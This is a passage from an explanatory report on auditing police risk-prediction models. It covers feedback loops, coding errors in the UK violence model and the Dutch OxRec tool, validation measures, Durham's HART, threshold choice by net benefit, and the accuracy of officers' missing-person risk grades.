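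In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and a synthetic population to estimate where drug users lived, and found drug use spread across much of the city. Police drug records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods. When they ran PredPol's published algorithm on those records, it sent patrols back to the same places. In a further simulation, they assumed that patrols led police to find more offences there, and the algorithm's predictions for those places rose. The study was a simulation, and PredPol's makers said they did not use drug offences, so it shows a danger in the method rather than what police did in Oakland.

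*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, explains the mathematics using an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the force draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If officers find a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its share of the balls eventually approaches 100%, even if its share of the crime is only 55%. The paper's remedy is to count discoveries less often in areas that police patrol more heavily. The shares of balls then settle at the true shares of crime.

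The main objection is that victims report many crimes regardless of where police patrol. If residents of A and B each report ten offences a week, the four-week totals in the example rise to 72 and 50. The ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.44, so a force that divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime would make a much smaller mistake. But A still has 22 more records than B, so a force that sends every patrol to the top-ranked area would make the same mistake as before. Ensign and colleagues also found that victims' reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it.

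Later evidence is mixed. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when police used an algorithm's predictions and days when they used an analyst's. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, and the comparison could not detect a bias that the algorithm and the analyst shared. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used survey data from Bogotá to simulate a model trained only on victims' reports. The model still misdirected patrols, because residents of some districts reported a smaller share of crimes than residents of other districts did.

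The feedback loop is a serious concern for drug and weapons offences and a smaller one for burglary, which victims usually report themselves. An auditor can test for it by separating records that began with a call from the public from those an officer initiated, then retraining the model only on the records that began with calls. If the ranking of areas changes a lot, police activity was probably driving the original ranking. Person-based models need the same test, since officers who visit someone with a high score every week have more chances to record an offence.

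The police developers at the National Data Analytics Solution had kept geographical data out of their models because of this problem. In 2020 they proposed an exception for a firearms model, arguing that decision makers needed to know where gun crime was happening.

### The coding error in the national violence model

The National Data Analytics Solution's violence model scored people known to four police forces on their chance of committing a first serious offence with a gun or knife. It used their past contact with police, words in intelligence reports and links to people already charged with such offences. The team believed that of every 100 people the model identified as high risk, 54 in the West Midlands and 74 in West Yorkshire would commit such an offence. In November 2019 the team called the model nearly ready for use.

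By then an outside reviewer had examined the definition, the method and the results, and had recommended a different mix of training cases, other algorithms and a finer selection of variables. The team had also planned tests on data from a later period. Neither the review nor the planned tests appear to have exposed the fault.

In March the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) reported a coding error "in the definition of the training dataset" to West Midlands Police's ethics committee. The team found the error when they began adapting the model to a new data structure. After correcting it, they could not identify people before a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision". They have not said what the faulty code did. Leakage could explain the drop in precision, but so could including the wrong people or mislabelling the outcome.

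One committee member called the error a "stark reminder" of the risks, since people could have faced coercion because of it (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, 2020). The team had already started looking for a new outcome to predict, but another member wanted it to work out first why the model had failed.

The developers tried five versions of the outcome. Precision was highest when they no longer required the offence to be the person's first, to involve a weapon, or to involve a gun or knife in particular. Part of this gain came from choosing a more common outcome, though even then only 1.9% of about 400,000 people would have it. The change also removed much of the model's purpose, which was to reach people before their first serious offence. The team acknowledged that many of the highest scorers would already have had significant police contact. Developers who try five outcomes and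 keep the best result also need fresh data to check whether that result was luck.

The team then suggested using the model to narrow down the list of 65 people from the Guardian exercise. The model rated 29 of them as elevated risk, and 13 of the 29 (45%) committed serious violence, compared with 37% of the whole list. But 29 people picked at random from the list would include about 11 offenders on average, so the model found two or three more than chance. Focusing on the 29 would also have missed 11 of the 24 people who committed serious violence. The team described the results as preliminary.

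In July 2020 the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. Its *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) explains that the committee had too little information on how the model would improve existing decisions, why its accuracy was good enough, and what would protect young people from harmful interventions. The committee's role is purely advisory, so the police could have continued (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*). In November 2021 the National Data Analytics Solution (2021) listed the model as paused.

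### Swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service

OxRec is a formula that estimates a person's chance of reoffending within two years. Researchers built it from data on Swedish prisoners, and the Dutch probation service has used it since 2018 when advising prosecutors and courts. Staff ran it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the software in 2025 and published its findings in February 2026.

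The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* identifies three programming errors, all present from the start. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in the general reoffending formula, instead of the published 0.571.

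The remaining error partly hid the swap. The software classed prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners, so the swap gave them the correct formula. Fixing either mistake alone would have given them the wrong one.

Other faults came from the data. Staff had no way to record a severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as not having one and underestimated the risk for those who did. Eleven of the 13 variables were also defined differently from those in the original Swedish research. That research counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch service also counted volunteering and looking after children.

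The inspectors ran simulations to compare the faulty results with those the developers had intended:

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The swap mattered less for violence because the two violence formulas are more alike. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gives the share of wrong assessments as "approximately a quarter", which rounds up from 21% and is far too high for violence. These figures come from simulated cases, so the share of real people affected may have been different.

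Researchers had tested OxRec on Dutch offenders before the service adopted it, but a study of a formula can't detect mistakes a programmer later makes when entering it into software. The formula and its weights were public, so anyone with access to the software could have compared it with the published version. Probation staff, however, could not see the weights on their screens.

The inspectorate warned the service in July 2025, and the service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary responsible, told parliament that new working arrangements had taken time to prepare. Van Bruggen (2026) wrote in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that it is impossible to establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because nobody can reconstruct what each probation officer would otherwise have concluded.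 The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice ministry, said in February that it intended to bring OxRec back once the service had made all the improvements.

### Recomputing scores by hand

An auditor can catch many of these errors by recalculating some scores from the original records. The sample should include high, low and borderline scores, and people from every group that the software treats differently. For OxRec, that would mean prisoners with long and short sentences as well as people who had not been in prison.

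For each person, the auditor opens the crime reports and custody records as they stood on the scoring date and works out every variable from its written definition, without looking at the developer's code. The auditor then applies the published weights and compares the result with the score that staff saw. Next, the auditor reads the records for the following year and decides whether the predicted outcome occurred, again without seeing the developer's label. The auditor should trace any mismatch to its cause, even if the risk grade is the same.

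The invented man from earlier has one burglary from two months ago and two assaults from nine months ago. If the assaults were not domestic, exactly seven of his 91 variables in the Avon and Somerset violence model should be above zero. An eighth nonzero variable could mean a duplicate crime or someone else's record, and a zero in one of the seven could mean a wrong date. A computer can run part of this check on everyone in the database, because the counts for overlapping time windows must be consistent.

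An auditor cannot calculate the score of a model like DARAT by hand because it combines hundreds of decision trees. But the auditor can work out the variables and the outcome manually, then run those variables through a clean copy of the saved model. This works only if the force keeps old versions of the model and old scores. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police plan to save a fixed copy of each DARAT result in their records system.

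If 100 recomputed scores all match, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. Occasional mix-ups between people with similar names could still go unnoticed, but an error that affects everyone shows up after far fewer checks. The inspectors found that OxRec's predicted probabilities were never exactly right, so a single careful recalculation in 2018 could have exposed the problem.

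## Testing accuracy on cases the model has not seen

Software can calculate every score as its designers intended and still predict badly. Some patterns in a model's training data occur only by chance, so a test on the same data can make the model look more accurate than it is. Auditors therefore need to validate the model, which means testing it on cases that were not used to build it.

### Freezing the model and choosing the test cases

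Before testing, the developer gives the auditor a saved copy of the model with its weights, variable definitions, outcome label and threshold, and nobody changes any of them until the results are in. Otherwise the developer could see a poor result, adjust the threshold and test again on the same cases, which would then have helped to build the model. The auditor also writes down in advance which measures to calculate.

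The easiest test uses held-out cases. Before fitting the model, the developer sets aside perhaps 15% of people at random and uses their records only once, to test the finished model. In cross-validation, a variant of this method, the developer divides the data into several parts and fits the model several times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call both methods internal validation because the test cases come from the same population as the training cases. If the model is much less accurate on the test cases than on the training cases, this suggests that it has memorised its training data. But a good result doesn't show that the model will work next year, since the held-out cases come from the same period as the training cases, reflect the same recording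 habits and contain the same kinds of labelling mistakes.

Testing a model on data from a later period than its training data comes closer to live use, because police may have changed how they record stalking in the meantime, or a local drug market may have moved. The auditor should leave a gap between the training and test periods. If a model predicts offences within 12 months, the outcomes for people scored in December 2021 are not complete until December 2022, so a model in live use could not have been trained on them before then.

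Testing a model on another force's data can show whether it depends on local recording practices. Suppose one force links a suspect to a crime as soon as a victim names him, and another waits until officers have interviewed him. The same man would have fewer linked offences in the second force, and so a lower score. A model that fails in the second force may still be useful in the first, but a force needs to test another force's model on its own records before adopting it. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) advises forces to choose only tools with evidence from such external samples.

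When dividing the data into training and test sets, the developer must keep all of one person's records in the same set. Suppose a girl goes missing 20 times from the same children's home. A random split of episodes might put 17 in the training set and three in the test set. The model could then predict the outcomes of those three accurately by matching her age, address and history to what usually happened to her. It would probably do worse on a child with no earlier episodes, about whom officers know least.

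*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for medical prediction models, specifies that no participant should appear in both the training and test sets. A test on a later period usually breaks this rule, because some people from the training years come to police attention again. The test is still worth doing because live use has the same overlap, but the auditor should give separate results for people who were not in the training data.

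The test set also needs enough outcomes. If 20 people in it have the outcome and the model flags 14 of them, its recall is 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. With 200 outcomes and the same recall, the range narrows to 63–76%.

### What AUC, precision-recall curves and calibration measure

AUC measures how well a model ranks people. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the 50 offenders and 950 others make 47,500 pairs of one offender and one non-offender. The error rates at the three thresholds imply an AUC of about 0.85, so the offender has the higher score in roughly 40,000 of those pairs. Even with an AUC this high, seven in ten flags were wrong at the threshold of 60.

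AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how rare the outcome is. It also covers the whole ranking, including people whose scores are too low for any officer to act on. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though almost nobody would then reach a sensible threshold.

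A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The earlier table of three thresholds gives three points on such a curve. A police team can use the curve to see how many more false alarms it must accept to find more cases. Developers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Random scores give an area equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.14 is poor if the outcome occurs in 12% of cases and quite good if it occurs in 2%. The curve does not show how many people the model correctly left unflagged.

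Van Calster and colleagues rightly argue that AUC is a clear measure of ranking alone, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve mixes ranking with the base rate and has no clear meaning. They reject the view of some researchers that the precision-recall area is preferable for rare outcomes because AUC makes a model look too good. A police team still needs to know the precision and recall at the threshold it will use, because these determine its workload and how many cases it will miss.

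Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual outcome rates. If a model gives 200 people a 10% chance of the outcome, it should occur for about 20 of them. To check this, an auditor can sort people into ten groups by predicted probability and plot each group's average prediction against its actual outcome rate. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie close to the diagonal line where the two are equal.

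A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe an ovarian cancer model that had an AUC of 0.91, although 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Conversely, a model that gave all 1,000 people in the earlier example a 5% chance of offending would be well calibrated but no help in deciding whom to visit.

Kent and colleagues report that research on risk tools has largely overlooked calibration. An auditor can run a simple version of a calibration check by testing whether the outcome rate rises from each band of scores to the next. This works even for scores like Avon and Somerset's, which the force says are not likelihoods.

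### One model at three base rates

Suppose a validation finds that a model has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. Three forces then each use it on 10,000 people, with a different base rate in each force:

| Base rate | People with the outcome | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 800 | 64% |
| 4% | 400 | 280 | 960 | 23% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 35 | 995 | 3% |

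At the lowest base rate, about 28 of every 29 flags are wrong. To make half of them correct without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.35%.

A developer can also make precision look high by choosing test cases in which the outcome is unusually common. If half of the people in the test set have the outcome, the same model has a precision of 88%. An auditor should check that the base rate in the test set matches the rate staff will face, or recalculate precision using that rate.

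### The Ministry of Justice's study of serious violence

Serious violence is hard to predict, even with a lot of data. In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the Ministry of Justice's predictions for people on probation in England and Wales. The prime minister had asked in 2021 whether sharing more police data with the probation service would help. When The Guardian reported in April 2025 that the UK was creating a tool to identify likely killers, the ministry replied that the project was only research and not an operational tool.

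The researchers studied 274,811 people, 90.7% of them men, who had a conviction and a completed probation risk assessment before 1 January 2015. The outcome was at least one conviction for serious non-sexual violence in the nine years to 1 January 2024. This category covers murder, manslaughter, wounding and similar offences, but not deaths caused by dangerous driving. The long window made the outcome less rare, but still only 4.5% of men and 1.9% of women had such a conviction.

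The researchers left out anyone who died, was deported or spent at least 90% of the nine years in custody. Nobody could have known in 2015 who these people would be, so a live model would have to score them too. The custody rule also removes some of the worst outcomes. A man who killed someone in March 2015 and stayed in custody until 2024 would not be in the study.

The researchers built more than 1,500 variables from probation, prison and national police records and from the databases of two police forces. Each person had only one row in the data, so nobody could appear in both the training and test sets. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test.

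They compared logistic regression with XGBoost and an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Logistic regression converts a weighted total of the variables into a probability. XGBoost, the method behind the West Midlands offender model, and the EBM both use decision trees. The EBM gives each variable its own curve, and some pairs of variables a joint one, so a reader can see how much each adds to a score.

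For men, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.137 for logistic regression, 0.140 for XGBoost and 0.139 for the EBM. The researchers chose the EBM because it was easier to explain than XGBoost. The EBM's lead over logistic regression was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. The researchers report that all three models outperformed the tool probation staff already use, but not by how much.

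They set the EBM's thresholds to be consistent with those of the existing tool. The results were:

| | Men, in-sample | Men, test | Women, in-sample | Women, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.3% | 93.5% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Precision | 20.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| Unflagged people without the outcome | 96.2% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 96.3% |

Flagging nobody would have been even more accurate, at about 95.5% for men and 98.1% for women. Setchi and colleagues take the similar accuracy on the training and test data as a sign that they avoided overfitting. This is weak evidence, because both figures mostly reflect people without the outcome.

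The researchers did not publish recall, AUC or calibration. The in-sample figures imply a recall of about 17% for men and 18% for women, so at these thresholds the models missed more than four in five of the people later convicted of serious violence. The same calculation doesn't work for the test data, where it gives a base rate of about 3.7% for both sexes even though the researchers split the data to preserve the original rates. They should publish the counts of correct and incorrect predictions to resolve this discrepancy.

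The result for women is especially uncertain. The test set had about 3,800 women, of whom only about 70 would have had the outcome, so the 4.5% precision probably reflects fewer than ten correct flags. The researchers write that flagged women went on to offend "1 in 15 times", which matches the average of the in-sample and test figures. The test figure alone is about 1 in 22.

Data from the two local forces, Greater Manchester and West Midlands, did not significantly improve the ministry's model, possibly because it already had most of the same information. For men, a model built only on local police data did about as well as one built on all sources, though with much wider margins of error. Prison records were more useful. Without them, the area under the precision-recall curve for men fell from 0.139 to 0.133. Recorded violence in custody was the most precise single indicator for men.

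The local data covered only about 8% of the people in the study, too few to build a separate model for women. Police had also deleted many old records under their retention rules, and the researchers had left out domestic callouts and other data held by address. Fuller police data might therefore still help somewhat, but the finding gives the ministry no good reason to start collecting it in bulk.

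The study has other limits. Everyone in it already had a conviction, so it provides little evidence about first offences. Some answers in the risk assessments were years old by 2015. The most dangerous people may also have had closer supervision, which could have prevented some of the violence the model predicted. The final test was only internal, on people from the same period and caseload.

### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

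Durham Constabulary tested its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) on cases from a later period than those used to build it. The force developed HART with the University of Cambridge to help custody officers decide what to do with people under arrest. The tool rated people as high risk if it predicted they would commit a serious offence within two years, such as murder, wounding, robbery or a sexual offence. It rated them as moderate risk if it predicted only less serious offences, and low risk if it predicted none. The model was a random forest of 509 trees and used 34 variables.

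Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, reports the validation. The developers built HART on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, and Urwin tested it on all 14,882 from 2013:

| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Other offence | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
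| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| Total | 11.9% | 48.4% | 39.8% | 100% |

HART was right in 62.8% of cases. Labelling every suspect moderate risk would have been right in 48.4%, so the model had some skill. But its accuracy had fallen from 68.5% on the earlier data, and its performance on high-risk suspects had fallen much more. Precision for that group fell from 48.5% to 33.8%, and recall fell from 72.6% to 52.8%.

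Urwin attributes part of the fall to a rise in recorded violence and sexual offences. Another likely cause is that the earlier figure was too high. The developers had tested each tree on custody events that were not used to build it, but they split the data by event rather than by person. If someone had been arrested five times, some of those arrests could have been used to build a tree and others to test it.

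Even the 2013 figures may be slightly too high. Suppose police arrested a man in December 2012, again in January 2013, and then for a robbery that June. That robbery would be his outcome in both the training and test data. An auditor would want separate results for suspects who first appeared in the data in 2013.

The outcome label was also imprecise. Urwin examined three suspects whom HART had rated low risk and whom police later arrested for a serious offence. Police took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third, so HART may not have been wrong about any of them.

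The force considered it worse to rate a future serious offender as low risk than to rate a harmless person as high risk, so the developers weighted HART's trees to make the second error more often than the first. In 2013 the model made about three of the less serious errors for each more serious one, compared with about two in the earlier data.

The share of serious offenders whom HART failed to rate as high risk rose from 27% to 47%, because it rated many more of them as moderate. Urwin's conclusion that HART had become more cautious is therefore true of these two extreme errors but misleading about high-risk suspects as a whole.

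ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reports much higher accuracy for HART, at 98% for low-risk suspects and 88% for high-risk ones. For those figures, a low-risk forecast counted as right unless the person committed a serious offence, and a high-risk forecast counted as right if the person committed any offence. By HART's own definitions, the respective figures were 78.6% and 33.8%.

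Durham's head of criminal justice ran the validation under the supervision of Geoffrey Barnes, who had built the model. Kent and colleagues recommend independent testing because developers' own studies can miss problems. In this case, outsiders can check the conclusions against the full tables, which is more than most forces have offered.

Durham later compared HART with its custody officers, using people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017. Thompson's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (2022) reports that HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. A random choice between three grades would be right only a third of the time, so the comparison to a coin flip in Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* understates HART's performance. But a lead of 1.6 percentage points is a small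 gain from a model the force had to keep updating.

Thompson also reports that HART identified 89.8% of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, compared with 81.2% for officers. The officers' figure is hard to believe, because they rated only 6.4% of suspects as high risk in the first weeks of the trial. Even if all those ratings were correct, officers could have identified 81.2% of serious offenders only if fewer than 8% of suspects went on to commit a serious offence, and in 2013 the share was 12%.

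According to Fair Trials, Durham used HART on 12,200 people and barred those rated high risk from Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution. If HART's precision stayed at its 2013 level, two in three of the people excluded would not have gone on to commit a serious offence.

The force told Police Professional that it stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refining it and to meet ethical and legal requirements. Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues say it stopped in 2021.

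### Choosing a threshold from the cost of errors

Durham had to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case. Any force that sets a threshold makes the same decision, even if it never discusses it. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold follows from the answer:

Threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed case)

If a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the force should act on anyone with at least a 10% chance of the outcome. If it is only as bad as four, the threshold rises to 20%.

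Net benefit uses the same judgement to test whether a model is worth using. It is the share of people correctly flagged, minus a penalty for false alarms:

Net benefit = (correct flags ÷ everyone scored) − (false alarms ÷ everyone scored) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one correct flag in the net benefit calculation. Van Calster and colleagues consider a model useful only if it has a higher net benefit than both flagging everyone and flagging nobody.

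The scores in the earlier example of 1,000 people are not probabilities, but a force can still compare cut-offs by giving false alarms the same penalty. The table shows the result per 1,000 people, for three views of how bad a missed case is:

| Cut-off score | As bad as 2 false alarms | As bad as 9 | As bad as 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −62.0 | 18.9 | 31.1 |
| 60 | −5.0 | 22.2 | 26.3 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 14.2 |
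| Flag everyone | −425.0 | −55.6 | 0 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cut-off is best under one of the three views. If a force considers a missed case only twice as bad as a false alarm, it would do better to flag nobody than to use a cut-off of 60.

A similar calculation works for published results. HART made almost two false high-risk forecasts for each correct one in 2013, so its high-risk grade was worth having only if missing a serious offender was at least twice as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk. For the ministry's model, based on the test figures, a missed case had to be at least about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm for men and 21 times as bad for women.

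People will disagree about the right ratio. The doctors whom Van Calster and colleagues describe would accept anything from 1.5 to 19 unnecessary major operations for each cancer treated. The usual solution is a decision curve, which plots net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds. If a model does better than both simple alternatives across that range, people do not have to agree on an exact ratio.

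Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the person flagged, while the force gets the blame for a missed case. A force that decides alone how to weigh false alarms against missed cases may therefore tolerate too many false alarms. The right balance also depends on what a flag leads to. Kent and colleagues suggest that false positives may be acceptable when the result is extra protection for a possible victim of domestic abuse, but not when it is detention before trial.

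Some developers choose the threshold that gives the largest gap between recall and the false positive rate, without deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. This in effect flags everyone whose predicted risk is above the base rate. For an outcome that affects 0.5% of people, it would mean accepting up to 199 false alarms for each correct flag, which few forces would knowingly choose.

### What a validation report should contain

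The best current standards come from medicine. Collins and colleagues list 27 items that any study of a prediction model should report, and most of them apply equally well to police models. Together with the measures that Van Calster and colleagues consider essential, they suggest this minimum for a police force:

- the outcome, the time window, the people scored and the decision the score will inform
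- the sources and dates of the training and test data, and any differences between them
- the number of people, cases and outcomes in each set, and how the developers handled missing data
- the full formula or a saved copy of the model, so that someone else can run it
- the threshold and the reason for choosing it
- the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the scores of people with and without the outcome
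- confidence intervals, and separate results for important groups
- any changes the developers made after seeing the results
- who paid for the test, and whether the testers had an interest in the outcome
- where to find the test plan, the code and, if the law allows, the data

A complete report can still describe a bad test. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate tool for judging a study's quality and risk of bias.

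Police forces should also publish a small table showing the number of correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and people correctly not flagged at the threshold they use. Readers can calculate precision, recall, the false positive rate and the base rate from these four numbers.

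## Comparing missing-person models with officers' judgement

Researchers have published such a table for the risk grades that police officers give to missing people. An auditor can therefore measure officers' judgement the same way as a model's predictions and check whether a model would do better.

### Who will go missing, and who will come to harm

Missing-person models make one of two predictions. Some estimate who will go missing, usually among people who have gone missing before, so that social workers or police can offer help beforehand. Others estimate which missing people will come to harm before anyone finds them, so that police know whom to search for hardest. An auditor of any such model, including Avon and Somerset's, should first establish which prediction it makes.

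The same person can rank high for risk of going missing again and low for risk of harm, or the reverse. A girl who leaves her children's home every weekend will almost certainly go missing again, but she usually comes back with no recorded harm. A man of 70 who disappears for the first time on a winter night may never go missing again, but he could be in far more danger.

Going missing again is also much more common than coming to harm, so a model can predict it with higher precision. Suppose a model has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 13% for either outcome. If 43% of children go missing again, 80% of its flags for going missing again are correct, but if 4% of missing people come to harm, only 18% of its flags for harm are correct.

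The 43% comes from *When children go missing* (Tansill, Cole and colleagues, 2026), which studied 907 children whom one UK force recorded as missing in the year to June 2019. Of these, 389 went missing more than once and accounted for about 84% of the 3,213 reports. The 75 children who went missing at least ten times accounted for more than half of the reports.

The researchers fitted a regression to half of the children and tested it on the other half. The strongest warning signs included criminal exploitation, violent behaviour, earlier arrests and being in care. Overall accuracy was only 1.9% lower in the test half, but accuracy for the children who went missing again fell by 6%.

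This test has two weaknesses. A child first reported in late June 2019 had only days to go missing again, while one first reported the previous July had almost a year. The researchers also took each child's background from police files, and a child who goes missing ten times gives officers ten chances to note an arrest or signs of exploitation. Unless the researchers ignored everything added after the first episode, some apparent warning signs may result from going missing repeatedly.

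Canada has a similar project. The University of Saskatchewan's *Predictive analytics* describes a laboratory that the university runs with the provincial government and Saskatoon's police. The laboratory's first project concerned children at risk of running away. Stockdale (2019), in *Saskatchewan Police Predictive Analytics Lab missing persons project*, writes that the models are meant to prevent and reduce harm to missing people.

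*Classification of Missing Youths Cases using Support Vector Machines* (2019) describes two models that a master's student built for the Saskatoon police. One predicted whether a missing young person would go missing again, with a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 9%. The other predicted gang involvement, with a recall of 43% and a false positive rate of 10%. It missed more than half of the cases involving gangs, yet its overall accuracy was 84%, close to the first model's 89%.

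Saskatoon also shows how a change in reporting can make a model out of date. In 2021 the city got an app that helps social workers decide when to report a young person missing. By 2023, reports from group homes had fallen by over 40%, according to SaskToday's *Saskatoon still among top five in Canada for missing persons*. Some children in the homes may still have been going out without permission, with staff no longer calling the police each time. A model trained on the old reports would overestimate how often staff will report a child missing.

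### How officers grade risk

In England and Wales, police grade the risk to each missing person when they receive the report, and the grade determines how much effort they put into the search. Doyle (2022), in *Missing persons*, sets out the national definitions:

- High: serious harm is very likely.
- Medium: harm is likely but not serious.
- Low: harm is possible but minimal.

A fourth grade, "no apparent risk", replaced the "absent" category in 2017. Serious harm means life-threatening or traumatic harm from which recovery would be difficult or impossible.

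Officers work from a checklist of about 19 questions. *Police risk assessment and case outcomes in missing person investigations* (Phoenix and Francis, 2022) reproduces one force's version, whose questions include whether the disappearance is out of character, whether suicide is likely and whether the person needs medication. Officers have no formula for combining the answers, so they use their judgement to grade the risk. In a survey of 215 sergeants that Doyle cites, almost half felt inadequately trained to assess the risk.

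The definitions combine how likely harm is with how severe it would be, so some cases don't fit any grade well. A man with a 5% chance of killing himself is not "very likely" to come to serious harm, but few officers would call his risk minimal. Officers seem to use "high" to mean that a case needs an urgent search, so an auditor should not expect most cases graded high to end in harm.

### Testing officers' grades

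The largest test comes from Doyle and Barnes (2020), in *Targeting Missing Persons Most Likely to Come to Harm Among 92,681 Cases*. They took 11 years of reports to Devon and Cornwall Police, from April 2008 to March 2019, and compared the first grade with whether police later recorded any harm. Harm could mean death, suicide, self-harm, mental harm, sexual assault or injury. The results were:

| First grade | Harm recorded | No harm recorded | Total |
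|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,436 | 11,824 | 13,260 |
| Medium or low | 2,045 | 77,376 | 79,421 |
| Total | 3,481 | 89,200 | 92,681 |

If a high grade counts as a flag, the measures are:

Precision = 1,436 ÷ 13,260 = 10.8%

Recall = 1,436 ÷ 3,481 = 41%

False positive rate = 11,824 ÷ 89,200 = 13%

Doyle and Barnes report a false positive rate of 89%, but this figure is the share of high grades that were wrong (11,824 of 13,260).

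The officers had some skill. Police recorded harm in 10.8% of the cases officers graded high and 2.6% of the others. Most high grades were wrong largely because harm was recorded in only 3.8% of all cases. For half of the high grades to be right at the same recall, officers would have had to cut their false positive rate from 13% to 1.6%.

Officers did much worse at telling medium-risk cases from low-risk ones. Doyle's later article gives the share of harmed people who had been graded medium: 84% of children, 43% of adults under 65 and 31% of older people. These shares, applied to the number of people harmed in each age group, imply that police recorded harm in about 2.6% of medium cases and 2.3% of low ones. The same article gives rates of 5% for medium, 3% for low and 14% for high, but those rates would require more than 5,000 cases of harm, and there were only 3,481.

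The age figures also imply that at most 16% of the children who came to harm were graded high risk, compared with up to 57% of adults under 65. Recall was therefore very low for children, who made up 59% of the reports, even though it was 41% overall.

Doyle and Barnes excluded 1,607 reports with no record of how police found the person, and these may include people who never came back. They also counted reports rather than people. About 72% of the reports were about someone reported missing more than once, so a few people who went missing very often could have strongly affected the results.

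Phoenix and Francis found weaker results in a smaller study of one northern English force in 2015. Of 445 cases graded high, 29 had a harmful outcome, as did 117 of the other 4,064. This gives a precision of 6.5%, a recall of 20% and a false positive rate of 9.5%.

The study's definition of harm explains some of the difference. It includes people whom police found dead, in hospital, abducted or harboured by someone, and people whom police arrested. Arrests made up 77 of the 146 harmful outcomes. An arrest can be a sign that someone is exploiting a child, but an officer who grades a case is not usually trying to predict one. If arrests do not count as harm, recall rises to 29% (20 of 69).

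Officers had graded eight of the 14 people found dead as medium or standard risk ("standard" is the force's name for low). Phoenix and Francis used the most recent grade on each report, so officers may have had time to reconsider. Fourteen deaths are too few for a reliable estimate of recall, but deaths are the most important outcomes to prevent.

### Why predicting no harm looks more accurate

Doyle and Barnes argue that officers' grading is "far less accurate" than grading everyone low and predicting no harm. Their arithmetic is correct. Officers were right in 78,812 cases (85%), while predicting no harm every time would have been right in 89,200 (96%).

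The conclusion does not follow. A force that predicted no harm for anyone would have missed all 3,481 cases of harm, and overall accuracy gives a missed suicide the same weight as an unnecessary search.

Net benefit is a more useful measure because it weighs the cases of harm identified against the false alarms. Officers' high grades produced 8.2 false alarms for each case of harm they identified, so they were worth giving if missing a case is at least 8.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Grading everyone high would have identified the other 2,045 cases but produced 77,376 more false alarms, or about 38 for each additional case. Officers' judgement was therefore better than grading everyone or nobody high if missing a case is between 8.2 and about 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

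The type of harm determines whether the true ratio lies in that range. Most people would accept far more than eight unnecessary searches to prevent a death, but perhaps not to prevent a minor injury. Doyle combined all types of harm because there were few cases of each, so the published matrix can't show how well officers identified the worst harms.

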